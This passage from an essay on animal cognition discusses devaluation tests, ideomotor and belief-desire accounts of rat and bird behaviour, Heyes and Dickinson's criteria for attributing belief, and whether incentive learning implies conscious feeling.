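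In a test of the idea, 15 people each played 270 rounds of a game. In each round, the player first chose between two options. Each option usually led to its own slot machine, but in about 30 per cent of rounds it led to the other option's machine. The player then chose one of the machine's two arms. Each arm paid out with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.2, and these probabilities changed from time to time without warning.

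When an option led to the unusual machine and the player won, a player who simply repeated rewarded choices would choose the same option again, but one who knew which option normally led to that machine would switch. The players' choices showed the switching pattern (p < 0.0005), so they were using knowledge of which option led to which machine. Yet after a win, players who repeated their first choice also tended to pull the same arm as before, even if they had now arrived at a different machine, so they had apparently chosen the option and the arm together.

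Dezfouli and colleagues argue that overtrained rats fail devaluation tests for a similar reason. They also report that habitual responding became goal-directed again during a long extinction session, perhaps because the sequence had broken up into single actions. This fits Bouton's findings that rats can recover goal-directed control after a surprise or a change of place. The account is harder to apply when a rat only has to press a lever and collect a pellet, because the pellet then comes at the end of the sequence, where a planner should take its value into account.

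The blog post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* raises a more general doubt about whether brains are divided in this way. It objects that researchers took the distinction between model-based and model-free learning from artificial intelligence, where it is useful to programmers, without showing that it matters to the brain. This doubt does not much weaken the behavioural tests, because a rat that avoids the lever for spoiled pellets without first pressing it again has used information that a single stored value does not contain, however its brain is organised.

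### Which way the link runs

The simplest psychological account of what such a rat stores is an association from the action to the outcome. When the rat is about to press, the association brings pellets to mind, and their current value makes the rat more or less likely to go ahead. This explains the effect of devaluation, but not why the rat thought of pressing in the first place.

In ideomotor theory, the association works in the opposite direction, so thinking of an outcome prompts the action that produces it. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* (Watson, Wiers and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of thinking about a light coming on, which activates the movement of pushing the switch. Thorndike rejected an early form of this idea.

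Evidence from people is mixed. Sun, Custers and colleagues (2020), in *Ideomotor Action*, had people learn which responses produced which outcomes, then tested whether an outcome prompted its response. It did when people could choose freely, but not convincingly when the task dictated the correct response. Thinking of an outcome may therefore influence a free choice without being able to trigger a movement by itself.

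Unlike either kind of association, a belief can be true or false. A rat that believes pressing causes pellets can combine this belief with a desire for pellets and infer that it should press. An association between pressing and pellets has only a strength, and does not specify whether pressing causes the pellets or merely accompanies them. The table compares how well the three accounts explain the main results.

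| Result | Action–outcome association | Outcome–action association | Belief and desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats push a pole less in the direction that earned a devalued food | Explains it | Explains it if a disliked food prompts its action less | Explains it |
| A signal for a food increases the action that earned that food | Needs a link in the other direction | Explains it | Does not explain it, since the signal does not make the action any more useful |
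| The signal still does so after the experimenters have devalued the food | Does not explain it | Explains it if the thought of food prompts its action whatever the food's value | Does not explain it |
| Free food reduces the action that earns the same food | Explains it if free food weakens the association | Has difficulty, because free food should also bring the action to mind | Explains it |

No version of ideomotor theory easily explains both the first and third rows, because the food's value has to matter in one and not in the other. This is a reason to combine the accounts, as some of the models that Watson and colleagues review do by adding a forward path from response to outcome. The rat might think of food, which suggests an action, and then check what that action would bring, using a link in each direction between food and action.

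A single link from each response to the food also does not easily explain an experiment by Turner and Balleine, in which a signal indicated which of two responses would earn food. Both responses earned the same food equally often, and both signals were paired with it equally often. With only such links, rats would have reduced both responses after devaluation, but they reduced only the response that was correct for the signal then present. Turner and Balleine think the signal selects a whole response–outcome association, a structure Rescorla had proposed earlier. One could also describe this as a conditional belief that pressing this lever brings pellets while this signal is on.

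An animal might also pass because the lever reminds it of the food. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a computer model in which the sight of a lever activates a representation of its outcome, more strongly when the simulated animal wants that outcome, and the active representation then favours an action. The simulated animal passes the standard test with two levers. The model is closer to ideomotor theory than to Thorndike's habits, because the lever prompts the action only by activating the representation of the food. This account is enough to explain the behaviour of the jays and Forkman's hens, with a tray or a dish in place of the lever.

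### Heyes and Dickinson's argument

Whether an association can count as a belief depends on what we require of beliefs. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that an animal's behaviour shows what it wants only if we know what it thinks, and what it thinks only if we know what it wants. A rat that ignores a lever may not want pellets, or may not think that the lever delivers them. An experimenter has to hold either the desire or the belief steady while changing the other.

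This is roughly how Heyes and Dickinson's 1990 argument proceeds:

1. Explaining a response R by belief and desire means that the animal wants an outcome O and believes that R causes access to O.
2. The belief and desire produce R through practical inference, in which their contents together make R the reasonable thing to do. If either changes, R should change accordingly.
3. An animal that continues to make R on an omission schedule, where R prevents O, is not acting on a belief that R causes access to O.
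4. Behaviour that looks purposeful may come from such a response, so an explanation by belief and desire needs experimental evidence that R depends on both.

An untested animal may still have beliefs, but on this view nobody is yet entitled to use them to explain its behaviour.

A drug experiment shows why the condition includes both tests. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* compares two groups of rats after a brief return to a well-learned lever press. One group had received MK-801, a drug that can interfere with memory, and the other had received salt water. The rats given salt water adjusted their pressing to both the food's value and the contingency. The drugged rats adjusted to the food's value but apparently not to the contingency, so a devaluation test alone would have classified them as goal-directed. One interpretation is that they no longer knew what pressing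 did and kept only a Pavlovian attraction. Their visits to the food opening, which were not needed to earn food, also declined after devaluation.

Allen and Bekoff objected that no single experiment can confirm or refute a claim about a belief. Someone who thinks an animal believes something can always explain a failed test by changing another assumption, such as what the animal wants. Heyes and Dickinson replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They had defended their tests as useful in practice, and had given the thirsty rats as an example of a misleading failure. But they wanted some way to reject such claims, because people readily see purpose even in a sunflower turning to the light or a mimosa folding its leaves when touched.

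Allen and Bekoff also wanted researchers to pay more attention to an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson answered that evolution makes behaviour look reasonable in normal conditions, whether or not the individual animal reasons. Only conditions that break the normal relation between act and result, such as Hershberger's retreating food cup, can show whether it does. This answer is persuasive for instrumental actions. However, an animal may be poorly equipped to learn an unusual task, as with the Eurasian jays that had to follow a rotation of foods through three compartments, so failure on such a task is weaker evidence than success.

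The dispute about omission schedules, the third step, was about whether pigeons and chicks might keep responding because they occasionally succeed. The other main objection, from Allen and Bekoff, is to the second step, the claim that a mental state with content can affect behaviour only through practical inference. A predator's "search image" of its prey, or a bee's "cognitive map", might be about something and influence behaviour without combining with a desire in a rational way, so an animal could have such a state and still fail the tests.

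Heyes and Dickinson accepted that mental states might have such effects, but asked how anyone could distinguish them from the effects of an internal state that is not about anything. In their view, an image or map has content for the animal only if it can control behaviour that is rational given that content. This is a good argument for using instrumental actions as evidence, because they provide a clear way to find out that a claim about content is wrong. It shows at most that behaviour would not reveal the content of states that cannot control such behaviour, not that those states lack content.

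Colin Allen (2001) argues in *Intentionality* that researchers can begin comparing species without first settling on a definition of what it is for a mental state to be about something. He thinks they should treat philosophical accounts of this as starting points, as chemists did with the colour and hardness of gold. Chemists used these properties to pick out samples, compared them, and revised the category when they learned about atoms.

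This approach also affects how precisely we can state what an animal believes. Some philosophers object that a dog cannot believe that a squirrel ran up a tree, because the word "squirrel" carries associations that mean nothing to a dog, such as a squirrel's kinship with rats. Allen replies that researchers can find out which distinctions dogs make and describe the belief accordingly, at length if necessary. Rescorla's rats, for example, distinguished bitter water from sour water after one had made them ill, so a description of what they expected from the lever should include the flavour.

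### Belief without a full set of concepts

Other philosophers have set conditions that an animal could meet without passing Heyes and Dickinson's tests. In 2020 Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak of Ruhr University Bochum proposed four criteria for animal belief. According to the university's summary, *What it means when animals have beliefs*, the animal must have information about the world, use it flexibly, store it in parts that it can process separately, and recombine those parts in new ways. Flexible use means that the same information leads to different behaviour when the animal has different motives, as when a jay that knows where food is may eat it or hide it.

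A devaluation test covers the criterion of flexible use quite well, because the rat uses the same information about the lever differently depending on whether it still wants the pellets. The test with two foods also gives evidence of separate parts, since changing the value of pellets affects whichever action the rat has linked with them. It gives less evidence of new combinations, although Adams and Dickinson's rats did combine a lever press learned in one place with an aversion acquired without the lever. None of the four criteria requires the animal to know that its own action causes the result.

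Newen and Starzak count scrub jays and crows among the animals that meet all four criteria. The main evidence in the university's summary is that jays switch from worms to peanuts once the worms have had time to rot. Worsfold and colleagues only partly reproduced this result with four jays. Brea and colleagues' simulated birds are also a problem for the criteria, because they store foods, places and times and combine them with hunger, so they seem to meet at least the first three. One could accept that a system this simple has beliefs or, if that seems absurd, look for a stricter criterion.

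Shea and colleagues require more structure before they call something a concept. They compare the mind to a Chinese restaurant where customers order by number. To the chef, "142" means Sichuan beef with rice and "147" means beef in oyster sauce with noodles. Each number is a complete instruction, but no part of it stands for beef. If the restaurant runs out of beef, the chef has to know separately which numbers include it. If the orders were written in words, the chef could see that both include beef.

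A rat's knowledge of levers and foods might resemble a list of numbers with an index of foods. The rat must be able to connect pellets, as a type of food, with each action that earns them, or devaluing pellets away from the lever could not change its pressing. It need not be able to use "pellets" in every possible thought about pellets, the way people use words. Shea and colleagues argue, on preliminary evidence, that the goal-directed system in humans does use concepts. Passing a devaluation test is not enough to show that any animal uses them.

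In *Making sense of animals*, Susan Hurley took a position in between. She argued that animals can have reasons for acting that are tied to particular contexts, without being able to use the same information in every kind of inference. She called these "islands of practical rationality". On this view, a jay might act for a reason when looking for hidden food and still be unable to learn from the timing of a tray's return. Thom and Clayton's finding that jays ignored those delays would then not be evidence against reasoning in the search for food.

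In *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, Andrews and Radenovic question whether a belief has to be a representation inside the animal. If it does not, they argue, researchers should begin by studying animals in their social and natural surroundings. This is reasonable for birds that hide food, since a Canada jay's behaviour in autumn may reveal more than its behaviour in a test compartment. But field observation alone would bring back the problem of the digger wasp, whose normal behaviour looks like foresight.

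The dispute may also depend too much on a choice between two labels. In *Rational or associative?*, which discusses imitation in Japanese quail, Papineau and Heyes find the contrast between associative and rational explanations unclear and a distraction from finding out which abilities particular animals have. Heyes, who had helped to set the strict standard of 1990, later warned in *Simple minds* against overlooking associative learning as a possible cause of complex behaviour, and against assuming that an associative explanation should be preferred whenever it is available.

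An association with a specific food can produce goal-directed behaviour, so describing the rat's knowledge as an association does not make it a habit. Calling it a belief predicts nothing new unless the word implies that the rat can do more with the information, such as take a detour around a door it found locked from the other side of the maze. Experimenters can test for that ability without first agreeing on whether to call the knowledge a belief.

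### Whether the animal feels anything

A goal-directed rat wants its food in the sense that the food's value controls its behaviour. It doesn't follow that the rat consciously feels the want, but Dickinson and Balleine think goal-directed action is connected with conscious experience. They base this on incentive learning, the finding that a thirsty rat often does not work harder for sucrose until it has tasted sucrose while thirsty.

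They suggest this happens because the system that registers bodily needs cannot directly set the values that the planning system uses. Thirst makes a drink taste good, the animal experiences the pleasure, and the planning system stores that experience as the drink's value. Conscious pleasure and disgust would therefore connect an animal's needs to its goals. Dickinson, for example, would have stopped valuing watermelon only when he tasted it again and felt disgust.

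On this view, a rat's need to taste the food again is stronger evidence than its passing a devaluation test. A rat that changed its behaviour without tasting the food again, as Rescorla's did, might not have needed an experience of the food.

Critics reply that the connection could work without any feeling. Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman argued in 2003 that positive and negative reactions can influence people without being conscious. If so, a rat's reaction to a sweet taste might also set the value of sucrose unconsciously. Another objection is that brains need a common scale for comparing food, water and safety, and reward-learning systems may have provided one long before any animal had feelings. It would also be easy to program a machine to update the value of a drink only when a sensor samples it. The machine would show incentive learning, but few people would conclude that it enjoyed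 the drink.

These objections leave open whether rats feel anything, because incentive learning is what we would expect if Dickinson and Balleine are right, and we might also expect it if they are wrong. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, sceptics usually argue that similar behaviour, even in closely related species, need not come from the same mechanism, not that animals lack consciousness. Heyes (2008), in *Beast machines?*, asks whether scientific studies of animal behaviour can address whether animals are conscious at all.

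Little evidence from birds bears on Dickinson and Balleine's theory. Hens seem to learn a food's value by eating it, but Forkman's hens and the jays tasted the devalued food as they ate their fill, so nobody knows whether they would have changed their behaviour without tasting it. An experimenter could test this by training hungry hens to perform two actions for two foods, then changing their motivational state. One group would taste both foods in the new state before the test, and the other would taste neither. If only the group that had tasted the foods changed its choices, hens would resemble Dickinson and Dawson's rats, and the critics' objections would apply to hens too.
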